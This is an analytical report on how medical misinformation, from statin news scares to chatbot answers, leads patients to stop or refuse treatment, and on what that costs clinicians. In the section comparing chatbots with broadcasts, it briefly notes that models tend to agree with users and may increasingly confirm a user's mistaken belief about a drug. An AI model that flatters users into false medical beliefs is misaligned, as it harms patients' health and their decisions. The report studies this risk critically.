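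In *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (2016), Matthews, Herrett and colleagues examined general practice records covering about 7% of the UK population from January 2011 to March 2015. They counted a patient as stopping statins if no new prescription followed within 28 days of the last one running out. After the media coverage, the odds of stopping were 11% higher than the earlier trend predicted among people with no history of cardiovascular disease (plausible range 5% to 18%) and 12% higher among people who had already had a heart attack, stroke or similar event (4% to 21%).

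These changes are small in absolute terms. Over the whole study, about 8% of prescriptions in the group without previous disease were not renewed when they ran out, and an 11% increase in the odds raises that to about 8.8%. But the records, scaled up to the whole country, suggest that statin prescriptions ran out roughly 25 million times in six months. At that scale, a rise of slightly under one percentage point would produce more than 200,000 extra stops.

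The increase was larger in older patients and in those who had taken statins for longer. The odds rose by 23% among people with more than a year of continuous prescriptions and by 10% among newer users. Matthews and colleagues suggest that people whose heart attack or worrying test result was years ago may feel safer giving up the tablets.

Within six months, the rate at which patients stopped taking statins had returned to what the earlier trend predicted. This rate doesn't show whether those who had already stopped started again.

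Among patients with a newly recorded high risk or a first cardiovascular event, the proportion who started a statin did not change. But doctors recorded fewer risk scores after the coverage (the odds fell by 15%), so fewer people got to the stage where a doctor would offer them a statin. Doctors or patients may have been avoiding the conversation. Some people probably missed out on treatment without being counted in the figures for starting statins.

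Prescriptions for glaucoma drugs, which people also take for years to prevent damage, did not change. When the team repeated the analysis as if the controversy had happened a year earlier, the increase in people stopping statins disappeared. These two checks make a general change in prescribing an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out another influence that affected only statins, such as the national guideline of July 2014, which extended statins to people at lower risk and was itself controversial.

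### From stopped statins to heart attacks

Matthews and colleagues estimated how many heart attacks, strokes and similar events would follow over ten years if the coverage had caused the extra stopping. The table shows their calculation, reconstructed from the published assumptions and results.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who stopped within six months | Observed stopping minus the earlier trend | 218,971 people |
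| Events expected in this group over ten years | 20% risk | 43,794 events |
| Events that statins would have prevented | 19% reduction in risk | 8,321 events |
| Allowance for people who would have stopped or died anyway | Removes about 23% | 6,372 events |
| Allowance for people who restart within a year | 66% restart and lose no protection | 2,173 events |

The 6,372 figure assumes that nobody restarts. The two estimates amount to between 1% and 3% of the people who stopped.

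The restart rate accounts for all of this threefold range. The 66% comes from an earlier study of patients who had stopped taking statins without having a statin-related problem. People who stopped because they blamed the tablets for their aches may be less willing to restart. If only half restarted, the estimate would be about 3,200 events.

The assumed benefit of statins looks low. A 19% reduction in a 20% ten-year risk prevents 380 events per 10,000 people over ten years, whereas Reith and colleagues estimate that an effective dose prevents 500 to 1,000 per 10,000 in five years. More than a third of the prescriptions in the study were for people who already had cardiovascular disease, whose risk may well exceed 20%.

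Other choices could make the estimate too high. A patient whose prescription lapsed twice may count as two people, and some who seemed to stop may have been making their tablets last by taking a lower dose. The calculation also ignores any benefit from stopping, such as relief from a true side effect. If the coverage caused patients to stop, a few thousand events over ten years is a reasonable estimate of the scale, but neither end of the range is a firm limit.

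### Australia's *Catalyst* programme

Australia provides a clearer test because its scare began on a known date. The science series *Catalyst* aired two episodes, on 24 and 31 October 2013, arguing that the benefits of statins had been exaggerated and their harms played down. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each episode. The broadcaster later withdrew both, mainly for breaching its impartiality standards.

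In *The crux of the matter*, Schaffer, Buckley and colleagues (2015) analysed weekly pharmacy records for 191,833 statin users, most either older or on low incomes. The number of people who stopped taking statins rose by 28.8% in the week of the first episode. This increase then shrank by 9% a week and was negligible after 18 weeks. In total, about 28,800 extra Australians stopped. Use of the comparison drug, a common type of stomach-acid medicine, did not change.

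The 28.8% is a single-week peak, so it doesn't mean that *Catalyst* had nearly three times the effect of the British coverage. The effect faded quickly in both countries, but Australian pharmacies were still dispensing 2.6% fewer statins than expected when the data ended eight months later. The British study did not measure this. The surge in patients stopping was over by then, but many had not returned to treatment. Others may never have started, or may have been taking their tablets less regularly.

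Schaffer and colleagues calculated that the shortfall was equivalent to 60,897 people going without statins. Treating 21 to 40 people for five years prevents one major event, so if all of these people stayed off statins for five years, there would be 1,522 to 2,900 preventable events. An earlier scare suggests that many would restart sooner. After a 2012 news story linked statins to diabetes and dementia, dispensing fell by about 2% and took a year to recover.

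Schaffer and colleagues cite a separate survey of 1,094 patients. Of those who had watched *Catalyst*, 11% said they had stopped their cholesterol medicine, and another 12% said they had stopped and restarted. About half of those who stopped had therefore restarted, lower than the 66% in the British calculation, though the survey relies on patients' own accounts.

### The Danish link to heart attacks

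Researchers tend to study scares that have visibly caused trouble, which could make news coverage seem more influential than it usually is. Nielsen and Nordestgaard (2015), in *Negative statin-related news stories decrease statin persistence and increase myocardial infarction*, avoided this by including every Danish news story about statins they could find. They classified 1,931 stories as negative (110), neutral (1,090) or positive (731), and weighted each by the size of its audience. They followed 674,900 people who started a statin between 1995 and 2010. About 14% did not collect a second supply within six months.

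Exposure equivalent to one negative news story reaching the whole country was associated with 9% higher odds of people stopping their medicine early, while the same exposure to positive news was associated with 8% lower odds. Compared with people who did not stop early, those who did went on to have 1.26 times the rate of heart attacks and 1.18 times the rate of death from cardiovascular disease.

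The problem is confounding, in which some other difference between the groups produces the result. Negative news about statins was also associated with 15% higher odds of stopping blood-pressure drugs early. Perhaps alarmed patients stopped all their heart medicines, but something else, such as a changing attitude to preventive drugs, may have coincided with the bad news. Jerry Avorn, a professor at Harvard Medical School, said in the Reuters Health article *Negative news about statins tied to people quitting the pills* that this finding was one reason the study did not convince him.

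Confounding is an even greater concern for the heart attack figure, because people who keep taking their tablets also tend to look after themselves in other ways. Those who stopped early also seemed more likely to die in traffic accidents, which statins can't prevent, although with only 216 such deaths the difference could be chance. The heart attack figure is at least plausible, since if statins cut risk by 19%, people not taking them should have 1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23 times the risk, close to the 1.26 in Denmark.

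Even if both links are causal, the news had only a small effect on heart attacks. Nielsen and Nordestgaard attribute about 1,200 of the 91,551 cases of early stopping (1.3%) to negative stories. They estimate that one nationwide negative story increases the risk of a heart attack by 2% through early stopping. That looks too high, because such a story would raise early stopping from about 14% to 15%. If the extra 1% of patients each had a 26% higher risk, the average risk would rise by only about 0.3%.

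Another Danish study, *Pattern of statin use changes following media coverage of its side effects* (Kriegbaum, Liisberg and Wallach-Kildemoes, 2017), found that the change in how many patients stopped taking statins after a media event varied with the reason for treatment. It compared 2007 and 2008, before and after the event. Among new users, the share who stopped rose by 5.5 percentage points overall but by only 1.5 points in those who had survived a heart attack. If that holds elsewhere, the patients who stop because of a scare are mostly those for whom stopping is less dangerous, and an estimate that assumes everyone has the same risk will overstate the harm.

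### How a chatbot differs from a broadcast

A chatbot's answer is private, so an error in it can persist for longer than one in a broadcast, which is seen by people who can correct it. Doctors publicly criticised *Catalyst* within days, but no cardiologist sees the answer that a man gets about his aching thighs. Privacy also limits how far the alarm spreads. MacKrill, Witthöft and colleagues (2023), in *Health Scares*, argue that media coverage produces symptoms partly by showing other sufferers and partly by repeating the story until the harm seems common. A single conversation usually does neither, so its effect should be smaller, although a popular chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer separately.

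People usually ask a chatbot about a drug because they are already worried. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to make them stop taking it than a news item is to make an unworried viewer stop, though some of them would have stopped anyway. Chatbots also don't reach many of the long-term patients who reacted most strongly in Britain, because people who feel well on their tablets have little reason to ask about them.

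Personalised answers probably have a stronger effect. After the German reports, which described young women as most at risk of clots, the average age of headache patients fell from 47 to 38. This suggests that people respond more when a warning seems to describe them, and a chatbot can refer to a user's own tablet, age and symptom. A chatbot could also use these details to reduce harm, for example by reminding a heart attack survivor how much he gains from the drug.

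Scares also fade, while people ask chatbots about side effects every day. A mistake can mislead new users for as long as the model keeps making it, so the total harm could exceed that of a short scare even if each answer has less effect. This harm would also be harder to detect, because an interrupted time series needs a date on which exposure changed, and harm that builds up gradually becomes part of the trend that researchers use as their baseline. The release of a new model that answers differently might provide such a date if enough patients use it.

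Finally, a chatbot can reply to follow-up questions, which a television programme can't. A worried user can ask whether he should stop his tablets today, and a good reply could send him to his doctor before he stops anything. This could make a chatbot much safer than a broadcast. But it could also be more dangerous, because models tend to agree with their users, and a man who insists that the statin is to blame may get more confirmation with every message.

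## Tracing refused treatment to online misinformation, in patients and families

Pharmacy records show a missed refill when a patient stops taking a tablet, but refusing a treatment before it begins often leaves no such record, because there is no prescription to lapse and no earlier trend to compare. The person who refuses may also be deciding for someone else, as parents do when they turn down a child's vaccine. Researchers have therefore studied parts of the problem separately, using experiments on what people believe and intend, surveys of parents, and cancer registries that record who went without standard treatment.

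### What has to be shown

To blame a refusal on misinformation, an investigator must show that the person saw the false claim, that it changed what they believed, that the new belief changed the decision, and that the decision left the patient worse off. Any of these may turn out not to be true. A father may read that a vaccine causes autism and not believe it. He may believe it but have his child vaccinated anyway because the school requires it. He may have decided to refuse a year before he read it. Even if he refuses because of the claim, his child may never be exposed to the virus.

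As with stopped medicines, only the refusals beyond those that would have happened anyway count as harm. Researchers seldom have trend data on refusals to estimate that baseline, but they can estimate it with an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the claim.

With chatbots, even exposure to misinformation is hard to establish. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that only the user and the company running the model can see the exchange. A doctor whose patient declines a treatment usually cannot find out what a chatbot told the patient.

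### Vaccine misinformation and intentions

In September 2020, before the UK or the US had approved a COVID-19 vaccine, researchers asked 8,000 people in the two countries whether they would accept one. In each country, 3,000 people saw misinformation that had circulated widely on social media that summer, and a randomised control group of 1,000 saw factual information. Dunning reports in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that 54.1% of people in the UK and 42.5% in the US said beforehand that they would "definitely" accept a vaccine. After the misinformation, the share fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK, equivalent to losing about one in nine of the definite acceptors, and by 6.4 points in the US, equivalent to about one in seven.

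People who were no longer certain had not refused, and many of them probably joined the roughly 30% in each country who were already unsure but leaning towards yes. Heidi Larson, who led the study, said that it could not reproduce a real social media platform. But scientific-sounding misinformation was more strongly linked to falls in intent, which is worrying because chatbots tend to write in that style even when they are wrong.

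### Misleading stories that reach millions

A claim that persuades few of its readers can still do a lot of harm if enough people see it. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the harm from each vaccine link by multiplying its persuasive effect by the number of people who saw it. In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed intentions to have a COVID-19 vaccine. They used those results, with ratings from other participants and language software, to predict the persuasive effect of 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of the US rollout.

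A less persuasive story can put more people off treatment if its audience is larger. As a hypothetical example, a false story that reaches a million people and puts 2% of them off treatment would affect 20,000. A misleading story that reaches 50 million and puts off only 0.5% would affect 250,000.

The Facebook links received 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 0.3% of those views, or about 8 million. Flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions more per view, but unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories reduced them 46 times as much in total.

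The most-viewed link, with 54.9 million views, was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but its headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. This is the same mistake as presenting every adverse event on a drug label as a side effect.

The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged health. A common, slightly alarming chatbot answer about side effects could therefore deter more people from getting vaccinated than a rare, wildly false one.

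An exploratory analysis suggested that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. This estimate is much less certain than the 46-fold ratio because it depends on how often people who say they will decline a vaccine actually do so. The ratio would still hold if that rate were wrong, provided the error was similar for both types of story.

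### Search results and whether a treatment works

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked sixty university students to judge ten treatments, such as melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. Systematic reviews had found that five help and five don't. The students said whether each treatment helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence behind it. Each student judged two treatments without help and the other eight after seeing a page of ten search results, of which either two or eight were correct. The team called a decision harmful if it was the opposite of the truth.

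| Search results | Right about treatments that help | Right about treatments that don't | Right overall | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly incorrect | 37% | 10% | 23% | 38% |
| Mostly correct | 73% | 56% | 65% | 10% |

Misleading results therefore left students worse off than no results, even though every page included two correct ones. Most of the damage was to their judgement of useless treatments. None of the students who saw mostly incorrect results about cinnamon judged it correctly. For treatments that work, accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points, which could be chance with so few answers. The experiment is good evidence that misinformation can convince people that a useless remedy works, but much weaker evidence that it makes them refuse a useful one. Still, believing in a useless remedy can lead a patient to take it instead of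 a useful one.

The test of refusal may also have been too weak. For some treatments, the team could not find enough pages saying that the treatment fails, so they used pages listing its side effects and possible harms. A 2014 experiment described in *Is googling risky?* (2023) measured something closer to the reasons people give for refusing. Participants who saw mostly anti-vaccination search results ended up knowing less about vaccines and fearing side effects more.

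Students who made correct decisions had clicked on an average of 3.7 results, while those who made harmful decisions had clicked on 3.0. Checking more results may have helped, or careful people may both check more and judge better. A chatbot's answer gives the reader less to compare because it merges its sources into one account.

### Experiments with chatbot text

People do not seem to discount bad medical answers from AI. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow an answer. The average rating was 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, but the differences could be due to chance. Participants were also no more inclined to look for more information after an inaccurate AI answer than after a doctor's. Because these were imagined decisions about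 someone else's question, the results are better evidence of what people believe than of whether they would refuse treatment.

It would be unethical to have a chatbot talk parents out of a vaccine their children need, but researchers have tested whether one can talk parents into it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. Each had a child who was eligible for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a cause of cervical and throat cancers, but who, as far as the parent knew, had not received it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the parents' average likelihood of having the child vaccinated within a year was 27.

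The team randomly assigned parents to see nothing, to read government health information for at least three minutes, or to talk with a GPT-4o chatbot for at least three minutes. The team instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated. One version of the chatbot wrote in its usual style, and the other wrote short, conversational messages.

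Immediately afterwards, the government leaflet raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33. After 45 days, the leaflet still had a modest effect and the chatbots had none. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported having their child vaccinated.

A message tailored to each parent's main objection did no better than a standard leaflet. This is mildly reassuring about the persuasive power of chatbots, because it suggests that personalised text does not always have more influence. The result also suggests that intentions predict behaviour poorly, so the six-point falls in the COVID-19 study may have overstated how many people would go on to refuse.

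But alarm may change what parents do more easily than encouragement does, because a parent persuaded to vaccinate still has to book an appointment and take the child to it, while skipping the vaccine takes no action. Forty-five days is also a short time to arrange a vaccination, and by then the team had answers from only 893 of the parents. More people dropped out of the chatbot groups than out of the group that saw nothing, which makes the comparison less reliable. These parents were also mostly reluctant to start with, so their willingness to vaccinate had less room to fall than that of a parent who intended to vaccinate and asked a chatbot a routine question.

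### Parents who skip or delay vaccines

Surveys can show whether parents who refuse vaccines believe false claims about them, but not whether the belief or the refusal came first. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine said it was definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. The figure was 30% among parents whose children were up to date. The difference remained after KFF allowed for age, education and political party.

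Across all parents, 36% leaned towards believing the claim. Those three percentages imply that roughly a fifth of all parents had skipped or delayed a vaccine, including about a third of those who leaned towards the myth and about one in seven of the rest. Even if believing the myth caused the entire difference between the two groups, it would explain only about a third of the skipped and delayed vaccines. The true share could well be lower, since a parent who missed an appointment for some other reason may later use the myth to justify it. Other false claims would add to the total share explained by misinformation.

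People who use AI for health advice at least weekly were also more likely to lean towards the autism myth, at 35% compared with 20% of those who never do. This is more likely to be because people who doubt official advice look in more places than because chatbots are spreading the myth. The *BMJ Open* audit found that chatbots gave some of their best answers on vaccines, and the gap was slightly wider for social media, at 37% against 16%. People without a trusted doctor or other provider were also much more likely to believe vaccine myths, even after KFF allowed for insurance and education. Some of them may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask.

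The harm from refusing vitamin K for a newborn can be hard to measure. Babies are born with little of the vitamin, which blood needs to clot, and an injection soon after birth prevents a rare but dangerous form of bleeding that can occur in the brain. Nearly all babies whose parents decline the injection will be fine, so those parents will have no reason to doubt what they read. To measure the harm, a study would need records of a very large number of refusals and some account of why each parent refused.

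### Relatives who search for the patient

When a relative asks a chatbot, the patient gets the answer secondhand. The relative may leave out caveats, so that "this sometimes causes muscle pain" becomes "this drug ruins your legs". The patient hears the claim from someone they trust and may never learn that it came from a chatbot. In the COVID-19 experiment, Americans who trusted family and friends were more susceptible to the misinformation.

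A bad treatment decision can also harm a family financially. Pogacar and colleagues describe Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with a rare cancer, who used the search engine Baidu and found a hospital offering an experimental treatment. His family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) on it. He later learned that there was no scientific evidence it would help, and he died in April 2016. Conventional treatment had already failed, so the search result probably did not keep him from a cure.

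### Anxiety from searching

Cyberchondria is health anxiety that repeated online searching causes or worsens. The anxiety can be a harm in itself, and it can also contribute to a decision to refuse treatment. Desai, Kainth and colleagues (2023), in *Role of Psychosomatic Symptoms in COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, cite a US poll in which 90% of vaccine-hesitant respondents worried more about the vaccine's side effects than about the infection. They argue that such fears can produce nocebo symptoms, which then make people more hesitant.

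It is harder to establish whether searching causes the anxiety, because anxious people search more and word their questions more anxiously. *Interactions between Health Searchers and Search Engines* (2017) examined records of real searches and found that users' existing concerns shaped the results they saw. Surprisingly, users who saw more alarming result pages were less likely to make later searches suggesting that they intended to seek care. Fear may have kept some of them from seeking it, or they may already have seen a doctor. The study could not separate the effect of the page from the effect of the user's existing state of mind.

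Searching can also calm people and improve their judgement. *Is googling risky?* describes a 2021 study in which people who read high-quality, neutral information about abortion worried less about its side effects. In the experiment on ten treatments, mostly correct search results raised accuracy from 43% to 65%. The evidence on diagnosis is less clear. In the Oxford trial, people who used their usual sources, mostly search engines, were better at naming a relevant condition than people who used chatbots. But every participant had some source to consult, so the trial can't show how much searching helps compared with having no help.

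### Cancer patients who chose alternative medicine

The best evidence that refusing treatment causes deaths comes from cancer registries. *Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.16 million American women diagnosed between 2011 and 2021. The registry it uses defines alternative treatment as therapy given by people without medical training.

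| Treatment | Women | Alive after five years | Death rate compared with standard treatment, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 2,106,665 | 85.4% | 1 |
| Standard and alternative | 568 | 81.2% | 1.45 |
| Alternative only | 273 | 60.1% | 3.67 |
| None | 49,713 | 47.8% | 3.53 |

Within five years, about 25 more women in every 100 died among those who had only alternative treatment than among those who had standard treatment. After adjustment for age, stage, other illnesses, income and similar factors, women who had only alternative treatment died at about the same rate as untreated women. We would expect this if the alternative treatments had no effect on the cancer and the harm came from going without standard treatment. Women who combined alternative and standard treatment often skipped part of their standard care. At stage I, 35% of them had radiotherapy, compared with 62% of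 women who had only standard treatment.

An earlier analysis of the same registry, limited to four cancers that had not spread, matched 281 patients who chose alternative medicine with similar patients who had standard treatment. The National Cancer Institute's *Forgoing Conventional Cancer Treatments for Alternative Medicine Increases Risk of Death* reports that patients who chose alternative medicine for breast or colorectal cancer were nearly five times as likely to die over about five years, and those with lung cancer more than twice as likely. Men with prostate cancer did no worse, probably because many early prostate cancers grow so slowly that doctors often recommend only monitoring them.

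Confounding could have distorted these results in either direction. In both studies, the people who chose alternative medicine tended to be younger and to have fewer other illnesses, which would have hidden part of the harm. Other differences would have exaggerated the harm. Among the breast cancer patients whose stage was known, 15% of the alternative-only group had cancer that had already spread to other organs, compared with 8% of the standard group.

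Ayoade and colleagues adjusted for stage, but Jeitler and Cramer (2026) note in *When "CAM" is not CAM* that stage was missing for 34% of the alternative-only group and 44% of the standard group. The adjustment also seems to have left out the tumour's grade and hormone receptors, which affect both survival and the choice of treatment. These gaps are serious, so the figure of 3.67 should not be taken as precise. Still, they seem unlikely to explain most of such a large difference, because randomised trials have shown that standard treatments for early breast cancer work.

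Jeitler and Cramer's other main objection is to the label. In one national survey, 43.6% of people with breast cancer used some complementary approach, usually alongside standard care, but the registry recorded alternative treatment in about one woman in 2,600. The results therefore apply to the rare patient who replaces cancer treatment with an alternative, not to someone who has acupuncture for nausea during chemotherapy.

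The registry also doesn't record why patients chose alternative medicine or what they had read, which is a bigger gap for judging misinformation. Researchers can use it to connect refusal to outcomes, but not to trace refusal back to misinformation. *Declining conventional cancer treatment and using complementary and alternative medicine* dates reports of patients choosing alternative medicine instead of standard treatment to the early 1980s, long before patients could look anything up online. In one survey it cites, 53 of 378 patients who used alternative medicine (14%) had declined all conventional treatment. Some patients today would therefore refuse treatment even without the internet.

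### People looking for confirmation

Some people consult a chatbot after they have made up their minds. A woman who dreads chemotherapy may ask for "natural alternatives to chemotherapy that work", receive a list, and tell her doctor that she has researched the subject. The chatbot's answer came before her refusal but may not have caused it. Even accurate information may not change her mind. In a 2007 study reported by the medical trade publication HospiMedica, researchers concluded that people's existing opinions can lead them to draw the wrong conclusion from correct search results.

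The best way to identify these people is to ask what they intend before they search. Sehgal and colleagues did this about a week before their experiment, partly so that parents would be less likely to guess what answer the researchers wanted. Outside an experiment, the wording of the question offers a clue. A parent who asks "Is the HPV vaccine safe?" seems more open-minded than one who asks "Why is the HPV vaccine dangerous?", but the second parent may have just heard a rumour that she would be glad to see refuted.

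A chatbot answer that confirms a parent's fears may still do harm. In the KFF poll, 45% of parents who had skipped or delayed vaccines gave a mixture of true and false answers about four myths and were unsure about at least half of them. Parents that uncertain might still change their minds, and a confirming answer could remove the doubt that would have sent them to a doctor. Researchers will therefore underestimate the effect of misinformation if they assume that every worried parent who refused had already decided, and will overestimate it if they attribute all of those refusals to misinformation.

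### Informed refusal

A competent adult has the right to decline treatment, even treatment that would save their life. A refusal is informed if the person has an adequate understanding of the treatment's benefits and risks, and of what is likely to happen without it. *Declining conventional cancer treatment* notes that many of the words for declining treatment, such as "non-compliance", have negative connotations. Counting every refusal as harm would also mean judging the decision negatively, even when it is informed.

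Many refusals are reasonable. A man with a slow-growing prostate cancer may prefer monitoring to surgery that could leave him incontinent. A woman without heart disease may learn how much a statin would lower her risk and decide the benefit is not worth a daily tablet. *Outcome analysis of breast cancer patients who declined evidence-based treatment* (Joseph, Vrouwe and colleagues, 2012) identified 185 patients in northern Alberta who had refused standard treatment between 1980 and 2006, or 1.2% of the total. More than half were 75 or older, an age at which some people reasonably put comfort ahead of a longer life.

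A practical test is whether the person would decide differently if they had the facts. A clinician can ask a patient to explain in their own words what the treatment would do and why they don't want it, correct any errors, and then ask again whether they want it. If a woman refuses a statin because she thinks it causes dementia, but accepts it once she learns that trials found no such effect, misinformation was the cause. If she still declines, her refusal is informed, even if a chatbot misled her. The test will miss some cases because people don't always give up a false belief when corrected, and a patient may give a polite reason instead of the real one.

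The right to refuse treatment is narrower when someone decides for another person. Adults may risk their own lives for almost any reason, but parents are supposed to act in their child's interests, and in many countries a court can overrule them when the child's life is in danger. An adult deciding for a parent with dementia is supposed to follow what the parent would have wanted. In these cases, even a well-informed refusal can wrong the patient, so an assessor has to record who made the decision as well as what they had read.

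## Measuring the burden on clinicians

Clinicians can spend much of an appointment asking why a patient refuses a treatment, correcting what the patient has misunderstood and then asking again. Health misinformation takes up this time whether or not the patient is harmed.

### What to count

Researchers can measure the burden by counting the minutes clinicians spend correcting a false belief, the extra messages and visits it leads to, the tests patients didn't need, and the patients who stop trusting their clinician. As with the other harms, the burden includes only work that the same patients would not have created without the false belief.

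Some of the extra work is also worth doing. If a woman with myopathy rings her doctor because a chatbot told her to get a blood test for her muscle symptoms, the call and the test are good uses of the clinic's time.

Patients can be harmed even when clinicians' workload is light, because people who act on medical advice from AI without first consulting a doctor add nothing to that workload at the time. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites an August 2026 survey of 1,250 insured adults, in which 15% had done this.

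### The Physicians Foundation survey

Most of the evidence on burden comes from asking doctors about it. The Physicians Foundation's *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation* (2026) reports a survey that the foundation, a US nonprofit, ran with the medical website Medscape. According to Medical Economics' *The trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026), 1,002 US physicians answered online between 4 and 18 March 2026.

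TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that 99.9% of the physicians surveyed had seen patients influenced by misinformation in the past year. Because nearly all of them had, their answers about how much it influenced patients are more useful. In 2026, 31% said it did so a great deal, up from 24% in 2025, and 38% said moderately, almost the same as the year before (37%). The share who said misinformation had a moderate or major effect on their ability to provide good care rose from 57% to 65%, and was higher among primary care physicians (70%) than among specialists (61%).

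The foundation also asked how often misinformation had particular consequences.

| Consequence of misinformation | Physicians who saw it often or very often |
|---|---|
| More anxious patients | 66% |
| Patients not following treatment | 49% |
| Refusal of recommended care | 45% |
| Unnecessary tests and procedures | 43% |
| Overuse of emergency rooms and urgent care | 34% |
| Breakdown of trust with patients | 34% |
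| More conflict during visits | 31% |

TechTarget describes the 43% as requests for unnecessary tests, but the foundation says misinformation contributes to the tests and procedures themselves. The difference matters because a request that the doctor turns down takes a few minutes, while a test also uses staff time and money and may lead to further tests.

Thirty-four percent of the physicians had no confidence that they had enough time to engage with patients who are sceptical of medicine, and only 14% were very confident. In *Doctors report spike in misinformation from patients* (Southwick, 2026), Gary Price, the foundation's president, said that dealing with misinformation threatens to take time away from the patient's actual medical problem.

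The foundation counts 74% as "not confident" that they have the tools and support they need, a group that includes everyone who chose "somewhat confident". Only 13% felt they lacked the tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*, so a shortage of time is the more common complaint.

### How much doctors blame chatbots

The physicians put most of the blame on social media. The table combines figures from The Physicians Foundation and Medical Economics for five of the sources.

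| Source | Contributes often or very often | Biggest single driver |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | 85% | 48% |
| Influencers | 74% | 17% |
| Word of mouth | 74% | 12% |
| AI chatbots | 33% | 3% |
| Government health agencies | 28% | 6% |

For every physician who named chatbots as the biggest driver of misinformation, 16 named social media. This is good evidence that chatbots were not the main source of the misinformation reaching American clinics in early 2026. The percentages for refused care and unneeded tests therefore cover misinformation of all kinds, and using them to estimate the harm from chatbots would overstate it several times over.

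The 3% is the share of physicians who named chatbots as the biggest driver of misinformation, not the share of misinformation that comes from chatbots. A source can be common and still rarely be named the biggest. For example, 57% of physicians called search engines a frequent contributor, but the five sources in the table account for 86% of the answers about the biggest driver, leaving at most 14% for search engines, news coverage and everything else combined. Besides the physicians who called AI a frequent contributor, another 49% said it sometimes contributes, for a total of about four in five.

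Doctors may also fail to recognise a chatbot's influence. In the American Medical Association's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* (2026), 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so, and 29% said that no patient had ever mentioned it. Some patients keep quiet out of embarrassment. TechTarget cites data from Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, in which 39% feared that their doctor would judge them. Other patients attribute a chatbot's answer to another source. A father may say that he heard something from his daughter, who got it from ChatGPT, and a patient who read an AI summary above the search results may say that he found it on Google.

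The survey's date also matters because chatbot use has been growing quickly. Price, quoted in Medical Economics, wondered whether the low figure reflected the survey's timing or meant that chatbots cause little conflict with patients, and concluded, "I think we don't know." Because of hidden use and recent growth, the true share could be several times what doctors perceive, but it would have to be much higher still to exceed the share for social media.

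### What doctors' opinions cannot establish

Words such as "often" don't translate into a number of patients. A doctor with 20 visits a day sees about 100 patients a week. If one patient a week refuses treatment because of something they read, the doctor might reasonably say this happens often, though it happens in 1% of visits. Another doctor might not say "often" until it happened every day.

Doctors also can't tell how many of the patients behind the 45% figure would have refused anyway.

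The increase since 2025 is more informative than either year's level, if doctors interpreted the survey's wording the same way both times. The earlier survey also had 1,002 respondents, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical misinformation on the rise*. With two random samples of that size, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, and the share reporting a moderate or major effect on care rose by eight points. But the past year also brought measles outbreaks and public disputes over vaccine policy, which may have made misinformation more common and doctors more alert to it.

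Lost trust is the hardest of the four parts for doctors to judge. The de Beaumont Foundation's *U.S. Physicians* compares two polls from December 2022. In one, 68% of physicians thought patients' trust had fallen over the previous two years; in the other, 21% of the public said their own trust had fallen. The foundation concludes that physicians underestimate how much people trust them. That may be right, but both results can be accurate, because average trust falls if a fifth of patients lose trust and few gain any.

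More recent polling shows little change in patients' confidence in their own providers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 US adults in August, and 87% were confident in their doctor, nurse or other primary care provider, compared with 88% in September 2024. This is consistent with a third of physicians saying they often see trust break down, because a few such patients a month could be enough for a doctor to say "often" but too few to show up in a national poll.

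Doctors' expectations about time can also be wrong. *Association between cancer risk assessment tool use and GP consultation duration* describes an experiment in which software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis did not lengthen simulated consultations overall, although clinicians commonly expect it to. The 13 GPs who had said they were worried about time did take longer with the software, averaging 15.5 minutes compared with 13.5 without it.

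### Timed consultations

Researchers have timed visits after patients used a chatbot, and in the two trials with results, the visits were shorter. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with 2,069 patients, specialist consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who first talked to a purpose-built chatbot and 4.41 minutes for those who did not, a reduction of 29% (plausible range 23% to 35%). Because these visits were very short, the saving of about a minute and a quarter is a safer estimate for other clinics than the percentage. Cutting a 15-minute appointment by 29% would save more than four minutes, and the trial is not evidence for a saving that large.

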